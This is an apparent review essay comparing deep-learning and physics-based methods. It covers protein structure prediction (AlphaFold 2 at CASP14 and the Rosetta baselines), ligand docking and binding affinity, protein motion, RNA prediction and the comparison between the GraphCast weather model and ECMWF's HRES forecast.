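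AlphaFold 2 also estimates the error in its predictions. For each residue, it predicts the score that its structure would get on a local accuracy test called lDDT. The test checks whether atoms that are close together in the laboratory structure are at nearly the same distance in the predicted structure, and averages the results over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that a separate part of the network learns to predict this score by comparison with crystal structures. The predicted score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100, where 90 or more means very high confidence and less than 50 means very low confidence. A pLDDT below 60 is a fairly strong sign that the region has no fixed shape, according to *Seasonal effects decouple SARS-CoV-2 haplotypes worldwide*. AlphaFold 2 also estimates the error in the relative positions of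 pairs of residues, which shows how reliable the predicted arrangement of two well-modelled domains is likely to be.

### What CASP14 measured

The trend line for the best models in CASP14 falls from a GDT_TS of about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. About two thirds of the 96 targets had a best model above 90. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group scored higher than AlphaFold 2. They equate a GDT_TS of 90 with a backbone error of about 1.5 Å and one of 80 with about 2.5 Å. The runner-up, the BAKER group from Baker's laboratory, averaged 66.9, which suggests a typical error well above 2.5 Å.

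Kinch and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6 on the 38 hard targets, of which 23 were in the free-modelling class and 15 on its border. The best models from all the other groups averaged 66.5, which overstates how well any one group did because the best model was chosen separately for each target. On a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, AlphaFold 2 placed 96.7% of the chain with an error of 1.4 Å and scored 87.0. The next best model scored 42.9 and had a strand in the wrong place. *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*, by Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann, showed that across the whole round AlphaFold 2's lead was larger on harder targets.

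At this level of accuracy, the experimental reference structure becomes doubtful, which was rarely a problem in earlier rounds. For one NMR target, the best computed structures agreed better with the raw measurements than the laboratory's own structure did. In seven other cases, one of the assessors examined 105 residues where the best models differed from a crystal structure and found that 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural position. Some of AlphaFold 2's remaining error is therefore error in the reference, and GDT_TS slightly understates its accuracy.

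The most widely quoted result comes from CASP's official ranking table, *TS Analysis*, which gives AlphaFold 2 a summed z-score of 244.0 and BAKER 90.8. A z-score is the number of standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) between an entry's score and the average of all entries on a target. CASP calculates z-scores for each target, discards entries more than 2 standard deviations below the average, recalculates, and adds up the z-scores across targets. Over 92 targets, the average z-score was 2.65 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.99 for BAKER.

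These totals do not mean that AlphaFold 2 was 2.7 times as accurate. *Improved Protein Structure Prediction Using a New Multi‐Scale Network and Homologous Templates* notes that z-scores measure a method's position among its rivals and not its accuracy. Suppose the entries for a target have an average GDT_TS of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. A model with 90 then has a z-score of 2.7 and a model with 65 has 1.0. If everyone improves, so that the average is 80 and the standard deviation 4, a model with 90 has a z-score of 2.5 and one with 84 has 1.0. The z-scores barely change, although the lead has shrunk from 25 points to 6. A z-score also depends on who else enters, so many weak entries make a good one look better. GDT_TS is the better guide to the size of the gap.

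### What the runner-up used

The runner-up entry, from Baker's laboratory, the home of Rosetta, also used deep learning, so the gap between 244 and 91 does not simply compare deep learning with physics. The entry extended trRosetta, which Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted inter-residue orientations*, the year after CASP13. In trRosetta, a network trained on 15,051 known structures predicts the distance between each pair of residues and the angles at which they face each other. Rosetta turns these predictions into restraints, extra energy terms that pull the chain towards the predicted geometry, and adjusts the chain until its energy stops falling. It builds 150 rough models, adds side chains to the best 50 and selects the one with the lowest energy.

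trRosetta keeps Rosetta's name and much of its software. It doesn't assemble fragments, as *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* points out, although that step once defined Rosetta. Yang and colleagues got very similar models when they removed Rosetta's coarse energy terms, but very poor ones when they removed the network's restraints.

Rosetta was still of some use for folding and refinement. Yang and colleagues used two programs to fold the same proteins from distances predicted by another group's network. Their Rosetta-based procedure reached an average TM-score (a similarity measure from 0 to 1) of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the other program. They attribute the difference to a better search and to Rosetta's general energy function. In CASP14 the group used Rosetta to refine its finished models, guiding the search with a second network that estimated the error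 in each part of a model. *Tertiary structure (TS) prediction and refinement from Baker groups* (Anishchenko, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reports an average gain of 4.4 GDT_HA points on 52 domains.

The top ten entries in Pereira and colleagues' ranking all used deep learning, so the comparison between 244 and 91 is between two ways of using it. AlphaFold 2 used a single network trained to go from the alignment to the atomic coordinates, whereas BAKER trained a network to predict distances and angles and used an older program for the rest.

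### Rosetta without neural networks

CASP14 also included a much better baseline, because the Baker laboratory re-entered its old server, BAKER-ROBETTA, unchanged since CASP12. Anishchenko and colleagues write that the server used templates, "classical" co-evolution and refinement. "Classical" here means statistical analysis, so the server did not use contacts predicted by a deep network. Kinch and colleagues also used it as their baseline.

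Entering an old program in a new round allows a better comparison than using its old scores, because the targets change from round to round and may become easier or harder. Here the old and new programs predicted structures for the same proteins. The figures below are averages for the first model each entry submitted.

| CASP14 entry | How it finds the overall shape | Average GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|
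| UNRES | Physics-based force field alone | 29.2 |
| BAKER-ROBETTA | Templates, statistical co-evolution, Rosetta | 44.7 |
| BAKER-ROSETTASERVER | Network-predicted distances and angles, templates, Rosetta | 59.8 |
| BAKER | The same, with more sequences, more refinement and human help | 66.9 |
| AlphaFold 2 | One network from alignment to atoms | 84.6 on the 38 hard targets |

AlphaFold 2 did better on easy targets than on hard ones, so its average over all targets must be higher than 84.6. It therefore beat the unchanged Robetta server by at least about 40 points. By the rule of thumb for GDT_TS, Robetta's average of 44.7 is below the level that usually marks a correct fold, while 84.6 is close to experimental accuracy.

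The table also shows how much of the gap is specific to AlphaFold 2. Baker's laboratory gained 15 points by replacing its old automatic server with a new one that used neural networks, and another 7 with more sequences, heavier refinement and human intervention. AlphaFold 2's further lead of at least 18 points reflects a better design, since deep learning alone does not guarantee such a lead.

The old server's z-score looks worse than its GDT_TS. Its total is −57.0, but −18 of that comes from the nine of 92 targets for which it submitted no models. If negative values count as zero, as in the other version of the CASP ranking, its total is 10.8. It would not be sensible to compare either total with 244.

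Robetta supplemented physics with known structures, which it used as templates whenever it could find them, and with co-evolution statistics from sequence databases. Even the older fragment method usually relied on a small neural network, such as PSIPRED, to predict local shape. Robetta still counts as a baseline for the performance gap because it does not use deep learning. UNRES is a stricter test of physics alone, and its score of 29.2 is at the top of the range for random models. Two other entries used the same force field, one with predicted contacts, which averaged 39.3, and one with template information, which averaged 56.4. Only the entry without such help measures the physics, because by 2020 the best contact predictions and many of the ready-made models available to groups came from deep learning.

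Pereira and colleagues list a better-placed entry among the methods without deep learning, VoroMQA-select, which came 13th. However, it used a simple neural network to score models and did not fold the protein itself. The runner-up in that category, MESHI, also estimated the quality of models. Programs that pick the best of the models that other groups' networks helped to produce don't show what those groups could do without networks.

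A serious objection to the Robetta baseline is that researchers had not improved it for four years, and the earlier comparison of fluid solvers showed how much an outdated competitor can inflate a gap. Four more years of work without deep learning would surely have raised its score somewhat, but the evidence suggests that this would not have closed much of the gap. UNRES, which its developers were still improving, gained only half a point between CASP13 and CASP14. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also report that the best scores had barely improved in most of the rounds just before CASP13, even though many capable groups were competing.

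The CASP organisers added a refinement category in 2008 because they expected methods based on data to reach a limit, after which only a physical treatment of the atoms could deliver atomic accuracy. They now think this was probably wrong. In CASP14, only four refinement methods improved the starting models on average, and no refined model came close to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 achieved directly. Physical simulation still helped when the starting model was good. A group led by Michael Feig simulated the motion of the atoms in models from another laboratory's deep learning server, and improved 21 of the 23 hard targets that already had roughly the right fold, by 5 points on average.

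### Single chains after CASP14

Pereira and colleagues regard AlphaFold 2 as a solution to structure prediction for "single protein chains which have a folded structure". The qualification matters because, of the 38 hard targets, the two on which AlphaFold 2 did not rank first were a flexible protein measured by NMR and a piece of a large ring-shaped assembly whose shape depends on its neighbours. AlphaFold 2 also predicts only the final structure. It does not simulate the folding process or explain how the chain reaches that structure.

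Other groups quickly caught up with the first AlphaFold. By 2020, automatic servers performed about as well as the best groups had in 2018, and the BAKER group predicted backbones that were on average more accurate than those of the best 2018 models. In CASP15 (2022) and CASP16 (2024), the leading groups based their single-protein predictions on AlphaFold 2 or its successors. Competition has shifted to protein complexes, bound drugs, RNA and proteins that change shape.

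## Predicting how proteins bind and move

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket of a protein and change how it works. To design one, chemists need to predict where the molecule will sit and how tightly it will bind, and both can depend on how the protein moves. AlphaFold 2 predicts a single shape for an isolated protein chain. In predicting binding and motion, deep learning's lead over physics-based methods is smaller or less certain, and it depends heavily on how many measured examples a network can learn from.

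### Placing a small molecule in a protein

Chemists call the small molecule a ligand. Its pose is its position, orientation and internal shape within the protein. The traditional way to predict a pose is docking, which *TEMPL* describes as a scoring function combined with a search. The scoring function is a quick formula for how well a pose fits. In AutoDock Vina, a popular free program, it rewards close contact and hydrogen bonds, penalises overlapping atoms, and accounts for bonds in the ligand that can no longer rotate freely. Its designers fitted the weights of these terms to measured complexes. The search starts from a random pose, repeatedly shifts, turns and twists the ligand, and keeps or rejects each change by a rule like the one Rosetta uses for fragments.

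Docking needs a structure of the protein, and it works much better if the user also marks the binding pocket. Most programs hold the protein rigid, so a side chain that points the wrong way can block the correct pose.

A co-folding network predicts the structure of a protein and its ligand together. The best-known is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* describes the network's input as the protein's sequence and a line of text encoding the ligand's atoms and bonds. The program scatters the atoms at random, and the network moves them step by step towards a plausible structure, a procedure called diffusion. Different random starts give different structures, and the program uses the network's own confidence score to select one.

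Researchers score a pose by the root mean square deviation (RMSD) of the ligand's atoms after aligning the predicted pocket with the measured one. By convention, a pose within 2 Å is a success. This limit is loose because a typical bond between two carbon atoms is only 1.5 Å long.

CASP16, the 2024 round of the blind test, included more than 200 unpublished complexes from two drug companies. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a control, comfortably outperformed every participating group. It placed more than half of the ligands within 2 Å, with a median error just over 1 Å, but many failures raised the average to nearly 2 Å. AutoDock Vina did much worse, mainly because of poor results on one of the four data sets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt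 that chemists choosing the next compound to make would accept an error above 1 Å, a standard AlphaFold 3 met about half the time.

This test was easy in that all four sets came from projects to refine known compounds for well-studied proteins, 189 of the complexes involved a single protein, and public databases already held structures of related ligands. It therefore does not show how AlphaFold 3 would perform on an unfamiliar molecule.

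### Molecules unlike the training data

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks on 2,600 complexes released after September 2021, when the networks' training data ended. For each complex, they found the most similar one in the training data. The similarity score is the share of the pocket that the two proteins have in common, multiplied by the overlap between the two ligands in shape and chemical features. If the pockets match by 80% and the ligands by 50%, the score is 40 out of 100. They counted a prediction as successful if the pose was within 2 Å of the experimental pose and the distances between ligand and protein atoms were also accurate.

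All four networks succeeded less often as similarity to the training data fell, and the trend was the same when success was judged by the 2 Å limit alone. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the networks largely memorise poses. The protein itself was seldom the problem, since AlphaFold 3 arranged the residues around the ligand nearly correctly in 92% of its predictions. The networks also usually found the right pocket, but they had more trouble when a ligand bound in a familiar pocket in a new way.

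Most published benchmarks can hide this weakness. In the benchmark commonly used for this task, 87% of the complexes have a similarity above 50, and Škrinjar and colleagues think this explains why networks usually score high on it. Gong, Zhou and Huang (2025) found similar evidence in a smaller study, *Assessing AlphaFold 3 for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances Docking in Protein Structures*, which tested the program on a family of persistent industrial pollutants. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on about 74.5% of the complexes in its training data and 55.8% of those outside it.

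A pose can also be close to the right place but physically impossible. *PoseBusters* (2023) introduced a set of automatic checks for this and reported that the AI docking methods of the time failed to generate physically valid poses. One check fails a pose if the distance between any ligand atom and any protein atom is 75% or less of the sum of their radii. Another checks chirality, the left- or right-handed arrangement of the neighbours around an atom, because a ligand with the wrong chirality is a different molecule from the one the user specified.

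In the tests by Škrinjar and colleagues, 23.4% of the predicted models failed the distance check and 16% failed the chirality check. Among predictions that met both accuracy limits, about 67% of those with low similarity to the training data passed every check, compared with 72% of those with high similarity. Boltz-1x, a version of one of the four networks, fixes most of these errors by adding physics-inspired energy terms that steer the atoms during diffusion. Its predictions did not meet the accuracy limits more often, so memorisation and implausible geometry appear to be separate problems.

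Škrinjar and colleagues also ran a physics-based docking program, Glide, on part of their set. Given the measured protein structure, with the pocket already formed around the ligand, Glide did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones are not harder for physics-based docking. However, nobody has that structure before the experiment. Given the pockets that AlphaFold 3 had predicted, Glide again did worse on less familiar complexes, and on familiar ones it did worse than AlphaFold 3 alone.

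They also tried copying the pose of the ligand in the most similar training complex, with small adjustments. This came close to AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes, especially when the 2 Å limit was the only criterion. The comparison favors copying, because they used the true answer to choose which complex to copy. Even so, it suggests that a good search through known structures, without a neural network, could achieve much of AlphaFold 3's advantage on familiar targets.

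They decline to call these tests a contest between docking and co-folding because the result depends on so many choices about how to prepare the protein. They think an experienced chemist who handled each case with care could get closer to the results Glide achieved with the measured pocket. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* compared many programs on several benchmarks and found that co-folding generally beats conventional docking but struggles with new kinds of pose. Networks can also help docking by supplying the protein structure. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, earlier searches for new ligands worked about as well with AlphaFold 2 models as with measured structures.

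Developers have seen the same weaknesses in their own programs. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces another co-folding network, reports that many poses within 2 Å miss critical ligand–protein interactions. It also reports a tendency to put ligands in whichever pocket is most often occupied in the training data, even when the predicted protein shape leaves no room there.

More training data may help if it is the right kind. The newer network Boltz-2 trained on more than 25,000 additional structures of all kinds, but Škrinjar and colleagues found it no better on unfamiliar complexes. A consortium of drug companies instead trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins with drug-like molecules. One participant estimates that the public database may hold only about 10,000 such structures. Inc. Russia reports that the retrained model gave highly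 accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test complexes, compared with about a third before the extra training and about 40% for Boltz-2. The work has not passed peer review, outsiders cannot test the model, and the gain may come from making more targets familiar rather than from handling unfamiliar ones better.

### How strongly a molecule binds

Chemists measure binding strength by the dissociation constant K_d, the concentration of ligand at which half of the protein molecules are occupied. A smaller K_d means tighter binding. The corresponding free energy is

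ΔG = RT ln K_d,

where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, and RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. A tenfold change in K_d is therefore worth only about 1.4 kcal/mol, and an error of 1 kcal/mol means that the predicted K_d is wrong by a factor of about 5.

Free-energy perturbation (FEP) is the main physics-based method for comparing two similar ligands, A and B. Simulating a ligand as it enters and leaves its pocket would take too long, so FEP turns A into B by small steps on the computer, once inside the protein and once in water. If U_A and U_B are the energies of the system with each ligand, the energy at an intermediate stage is, in the simplest scheme,

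U_λ = (1 − λ)U_A + λU_B,

where λ rises from 0 to 1. At each stage, the program simulates the motion of all the atoms and records how much the energy would change if λ moved to its next value, λ′. The free-energy difference between the two stages is

ΔG(λ→λ′) = −RT ln⟨exp(−(U_λ′ − U_λ)/RT)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean the average over the simulation at λ. The sum over all the stages is the cost of changing A into B. Subtracting the cost in water from the cost in the protein gives the difference in binding. Suppose the change costs 3.0 kcal/mol in the protein and 4.4 in water. The difference is −1.4 kcal/mol, so B binds about ten times as tightly as A.

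FEP uses small stages because the average is reliable only if neighbouring stages are similar, but this requires a lot of computation. With 12 stages, each simulated for 5 nanoseconds in the protein and another 5 in water, one comparison takes 120 nanoseconds of simulated motion, or 120 million steps of a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond). At every step, the computer calculates the forces on tens of thousands of atoms, usually from a fitted force field rather than from quantum mechanics.

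Boltz-2 predicts a compound's pose and binding strength together in one run. Its developers claim in *Boltz-2* that it approaches the accuracy of FEP on public benchmarks with a fraction of the computation. One of their tests used 876 measurements on series of related compounds, and another used four proteins that had results from other physics-based methods. The developers removed from the training data any protein whose sequence was at least 90% identical to one in the benchmark. This filter is lenient, since Škrinjar and colleagues found that even a 40% limit misses many proteins with the same fold, pocket and way of binding. The network may therefore have trained on close relatives of its test proteins.

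*BoltzOmics* compared Boltz-2 with three docking programs, including AutoDock Vina, and two networks that predict binding without building a structure. The test used normal and mutant forms of four medically important proteins. The figures below are Pearson correlations between predicted and measured binding, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

| Method | Normal proteins | Mutant proteins |
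|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Docking programs | 0.45–0.50 | 0.36–0.40 |
| Networks without structures | 0.17–0.33 | 0.23–0.34 |

Boltz-2 clearly outperforms docking, but its correlation drops much more than docking's on the mutants. Public databases contain many measurements for these well-studied proteins, so some of its lead on the normal forms may come from familiarity with them. Docking is also a weak baseline for binding strength, since its scoring functions sacrifice accuracy for speed. The table provides little evidence about the comparison with FEP. It also doesn't show that any neural network will beat a physics-based program, because the two networks without structures did worse than docking.

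CASP16 included a blind test of binding strength predictions. The assessors removed 18 of the original 140 measurements after discovering that patents or papers had already disclosed them, according to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*. Twenty-eight groups submitted predictions in the first stage. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the results very unsuccessful, with a Kendall's τ of 0.42. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of compounds ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

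Kendall's τ is usually lower than a Pearson correlation for the same data. If the predicted and measured values follow a joint normal distribution, a τ of 0.42 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of sin(π × 0.42 / 2), or about 0.61, so the blind result is closer to the published correlations than it first appears. In a second stage, the organisers gave participants the measured structures of the complexes. The predictions did not improve, so errors in the pose cannot have been the main obstacle.

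*FlowDock*, which introduces the fifth-placed program, notes that the top five entries all used models trained on data. Machine learning led this category, but its predictions would still mislead a chemist about more than a quarter of pairs. CASP16 took place before Boltz-2 was released, so it does not test the claim that Boltz-2 approaches FEP.

### Proteins in motion

A protein moves constantly, and some of its shapes matter more than the one recorded in a structure database. For example, a drug may bind in a pocket that is open only occasionally. Molecular dynamics, the physics-based way to study this motion, calculates the force on every atom, uses Newton's laws to move the atoms forward by about a femtosecond, and repeats. *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* estimates that simulating a microsecond to a millisecond takes 10⁹ to 10¹² steps.

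A long enough simulation shows how much time the protein spends in each shape. If it spends a fraction p₁ in one shape and p₂ in another, the free-energy difference between them is −RT ln(p₁/p₂). A protein may stay in one shape for most of a simulation, so researchers need to run it long enough to see many changes between shapes.

BioEmu, a diffusion network from Microsoft Research, generates separate snapshots of a protein without simulating its motion, in roughly the proportions in which the shapes occur. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that it generates thousands of independent structures per hour on one graphics processor. Its speed advantage over simulation depends on how often the protein changes shape. If a graphics processor simulates one microsecond of motion a day, a protein that changes shape every 100 microseconds needs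 about 100 days, or 2,400 hours, of simulation for each independent sample. A network that makes 1,000 samples an hour is then 2.4 million times faster. For a protein that changes shape every microsecond, the ratio falls to 24,000.

Neither figure compares speeds at equal error. BioEmu's developers report an error of about 1 kcal/mol in predicting both the free-energy differences between shapes seen in millisecond-long simulations and the effect of single mutations on the stability of folded proteins. An error of that size matters when two shapes are close in energy. If a protein spends 90% of its time in one shape and 10% in another, a prediction that is off by 1 kcal/mol could give 98% or 62% for the first shape.

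BioEmu also depends heavily on the method it replaces. Its developers trained it on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, together with laboratory measurements of protein stability. At a microsecond a day, that much simulation would take one graphics processor about 550 years. BioEmu can spread this computation over many proteins, but it tends to reproduce errors in the force field. In the test on shapes, simulation is also the reference, so BioEmu could at best match it. The mutation test is stronger evidence because its reference is experimental.

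The reported accuracy does not cover binding strength or how fast a protein changes shape. The model's developers also warn that this accuracy may not hold for proteins unlike those in the training data. Independent snapshots do not show how long a protein takes to move between shapes, so researchers still need molecular dynamics for that.

Blind tests of protein motion are few, and neither approach has done well in them. CASP16 had ten targets with more than one distinct shape, some containing DNA or RNA. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one prediction reached high accuracy for a previously unseen shape. In another test, groups predicted the range of positions of a flexible six-residue link between two parts of a bacterial protein. Some groups used AlphaFold 3, and others used approximate simulations. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of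 laboratory data, and the predictions that best fitted one kind ranked poorly on the other.

### RNA

RNA, the chemical relative of DNA that carries genetic messages and does many other jobs in cells, also folds into complicated shapes. Its chain has four kinds of unit, called bases, which pair up to hold the fold together. CASP16 had 42 targets in this area, and *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, by Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, reports that 65 groups took part. For natural RNAs of a previously unseen shape, no prediction had a TM-score above 0.8.

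Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the best deep-learning methods were no better than traditional ones, and that both did very badly without a related structure to use as a template. Most predictions got the standard base pairs right but missed the unusual pairs that help determine the overall shape. The closest model of one RNA contained none of its six unusual pairs and added one that does not exist.

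CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis* ranks Vfold first, with a summed z-score of 26.4, followed by two groups at about 23.1. Vfold averaged 0.83 per target, far below AlphaFold 2's 2.65 in 2020, although the two rankings combine different accuracy measures. The Vfold group used a physics-based program with AlphaFold 3, and its predictions were better than those of the AlphaFold 3 server alone. A similar combination led in predicting how antibodies bind, although scores were poor on three of the eight targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cannot tell how much of that success came from the physics.

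They think the RNA results were weak mainly because of a shortage of training data. The public database gained only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. A later contest, in which more than 1,700 teams predicted 43 unreleased RNA structures, supports this. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* reports that the top three entries matched the CASP16 winners within statistical error. The best strategy was to search for known structures to use as templates, without deep learning.

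Newer networks may narrow the shortfall. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, a Chinese news report, describes a network called RNAbpFlow that predicted 12 of 14 RNA targets correctly, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3. Unlike AlphaFold 3, however, RNAbpFlow also receives information about which bases pair, and existing programs still do better on larger RNAs. Miao (2026), reviewing a separate series of blind RNA tests, lists the overall fold, unusual base pairs and physical realism as persistent failures of recent programs.

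CASP released 35 RNA targets in CASP17, the 2026 round. The first news from the closing meeting is about rankings. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency that a team from Tianjin came first among automatic servers on complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. The team's program runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best candidate. Coming first does not show how accurate the predictions were, since Vfold also came first in 2024, when most RNA models were poor.

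## Single weather forecasts: GraphCast and numerical weather prediction

AI weather models have far more data to learn from than networks that predict RNA shapes, which have too few measured examples. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the whole atmosphere for every hour since 1940. The physics-based method they compete with, numerical weather prediction (NWP), is also stronger than Rosetta was at proteins, and weather services have steadily improved its accuracy for decades.

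The usual baseline is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES is a single forecast of the weather up to 10 days ahead, whereas an ensemble consists of many forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes.

### From observations to a forecast

NWP begins with observations from satellites, weather balloons, ground stations, aircraft, ships and buoys. Most cells of the grid contain no instrument at any given moment. Satellites cover more of the grid, but they measure radiation rather than the temperature and humidity that the equations need.

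Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining the observations with a short forecast from a few hours earlier. Each source counts in proportion to its reliability. For a single temperature x, the method finds the value that minimises

J(x) = (x − x_b)² / σ_b² + (x − y)² / σ_o²,

where x_b is the earlier forecast, y is the measurement, and σ_b and σ_o are their typical errors. Suppose the earlier forecast was 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer shows 12 °C with a typical error of 0.5 °C. The minimum is at 11.6 °C, much closer to the more reliable thermometer.

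The real system solves this problem for the whole atmosphere at once. For satellite data, it calculates the radiation that a candidate state would give off and compares it with the measurement. ECMWF's version, 4D-Var, also accounts for time by searching for the starting state from which the model's equations best reproduce all the observations over several hours. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the present weather, and it depends on the physics-based model as well as the instruments.

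The forecast model then applies the laws of motion, the conservation of mass and energy, and the transport of water vapour to each cell. In the simplest scheme, wind changes the temperature of a cell by

ΔT = −u (T − T_up) Δt / Δx,

where u is the wind speed, T_up is the temperature of the neighbouring cell upwind, Δt is the time step and Δx is the width of a cell. If the wind blows at 10 metres per second, the upwind cell is 1 °C colder, the cells are 9 km wide and the step is 450 seconds, the cell cools by 0.5 °C. The model repeats calculations like this one for every quantity, cell and step until it reaches day 10.

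Turbulent eddies, like clouds, need fitted formulas. A simple one for the share of a cell that cloud covers is

C = 1 − √((1 − h) / (1 − h_c)),

where h is the cell's average relative humidity and h_c is the humidity at which cloud starts to form. With h at 95% and h_c at 80%, half the cell is cloudy. If h_c is 90%, the cloud cover falls to 29%. A poor choice of such a constant affects the sunlight that reaches the ground, then the temperature, and eventually the wind.

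HRES forecasts therefore go wrong both because the analysis contains errors, which grow as the forecast runs, and because the grid and the fitted formulas are only approximations. ECMWF improves HRES with more computing and better formulas, usually in one or two upgrades a year. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (*Science*, 2023), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues argue that this process makes poor use of the enormous archive of past weather, because experts have to use it to improve the equations by hand. Their network, GraphCast, learns from the archive directly.

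### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast takes as input the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier. Each state covers a 0.25° grid of 1,038,240 points, spaced about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has values for five surface variables, such as temperature two metres above the ground, and for six atmospheric variables at each of 37 pressure levels. That makes 227 values per point and more than 235 million per state.

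The network predicts how each value will change over the next six hours and adds the change to the current state. It then uses the predicted state as input for the next step, so early errors carry over into later steps, as they do in NWP. Forty steps make a 10-day forecast.

GraphCast is a graph neural network, which passes information along connections between points. An encoder transfers the weather data from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 points spread almost evenly over the globe. In each of 16 rounds, the network computes a message for every connection from the numbers stored at its two ends, adds up the messages that arrive at each point, and uses the total to update the numbers stored there. A decoder transfers the result back to the grid.

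Lam and colleagues built the mesh by starting with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and splitting every triangle into four, six times. They kept the connections from every stage, so the lengths range from about 110 km to about 7,000 km. When they trained a version with only the short connections, it no longer beat HRES on geopotential, a measure of the height of a pressure level, at lead times under five days. One likely reason is that 16 steps along short connections carry information less than 2,000 km, while a pressure wave can travel more than 6,000 km in six hours.

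Training used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. It adjusted the network's 36.7 million weights to reduce the average squared error, with errors in the dense air near the ground counting for more. The first 300,000 adjustments used forecasts of a single six-hour step. The last 11,000 used forecasts that gradually lengthened to 12 steps, or three days, so that the network also learned to make predictions from its own imperfect output. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised chips.

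ERA5 uses a version of ECMWF's physics-based model that was in service in 2016, but GraphCast can do better than copy that model because it can also learn from the observations that correct ERA5's states in every 12-hour window. These corrections make the sequence of states follow the real weather, including changes that the equations alone would have missed.

### Two measures of error

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of a forecast's error, with large errors weighted more heavily. For one quantity at one lead time, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks, it is

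RMSE = √( Σ aᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² ),

where fᵢ is the forecast at point i, oᵢ is the true value, and aᵢ is the share of the Earth's surface that the point represents. Lam and colleagues average this over all the forecasts in the test period.

The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether the forecast puts unusual weather in the right places. Let f′ᵢ and o′ᵢ be the differences of the forecast and the true value from the normal weather for that place and date. Then

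ACC = Σ aᵢ f′ᵢ o′ᵢ / √( Σ aᵢ f′ᵢ² × Σ aᵢ o′ᵢ² ),

which is 1 for a perfect pattern and about 0 for one unrelated to the truth.

Suppose the normal temperature is 10 °C in four regions of equal size, the true temperatures are 14, 8, 12 and 6 °C, and the forecast is 12, 9, 11 and 8 °C. Each forecast departure from normal is in the right direction but half as large as the true one. The forecast's ACC is 1, while its RMSE is about 1.6 °C. A forecast can thus have a perfect ACC and still understate every warm and cold spell.

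### The 2018 test

Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on the weather of 2018, after fixing the network's design using only data up to 2017. They compared its forecasts with those of HRES for temperature, humidity, geopotential and two wind components at 13 pressure levels, plus four surface quantities. These 69 combinations of variable and height, each forecast at 20 lead times from 12 hours to 10 days, gave 1,380 targets. GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of them, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. Its error was roughly 7% to 14% lower for geopotential at 500 hPa (about 5.5 km up), which forecasters use as a headline measure.

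The two systems differ in more than their use of learning.

| | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | 0.1° | 0.25° |
| Vertical levels | 137 | 37 |
| Starting state | ECMWF's operational analysis | ERA5 |
| Truth in the 2018 test | Starting states of later HRES forecasts | ERA5 |
| Time for a 10-day forecast | About an hour on 11,664 processor cores | Under a minute on one chip |

Lam and colleagues converted the HRES forecasts to GraphCast's coarser grid before comparing the two. This is reasonable for temperature or pressure over large areas, but the comparison leaves out the finer detail that HRES provides. They made no claims about rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases.

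The GraphCast paper scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against HRES's own analysis. If it had scored HRES against ERA5, HRES would have had an error before the forecast began, because the two analyses differ. With separate references, both systems start at zero error, which is fairer at short lead times. However, ERA5 comes from a coarser model than HRES, so it contains less small-scale weather for a forecast to get wrong, which may have helped GraphCast a little.

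The researchers also made sure that GraphCast did not start with later information than HRES. HRES starts from an analysis that includes observations made up to three hours after the start time. GraphCast starts from ERA5, which includes observations up to nine hours after midnight and noon, but only three hours after 06:00 and 18:00. The researchers therefore started every GraphCast forecast in the comparison at 06:00 or 18:00. HRES runs from those times stop before day 4, so for longer lead times they used the HRES runs from midnight and noon, which tend to have slightly smaller errors. Any remaining bias from this choice favours HRES.

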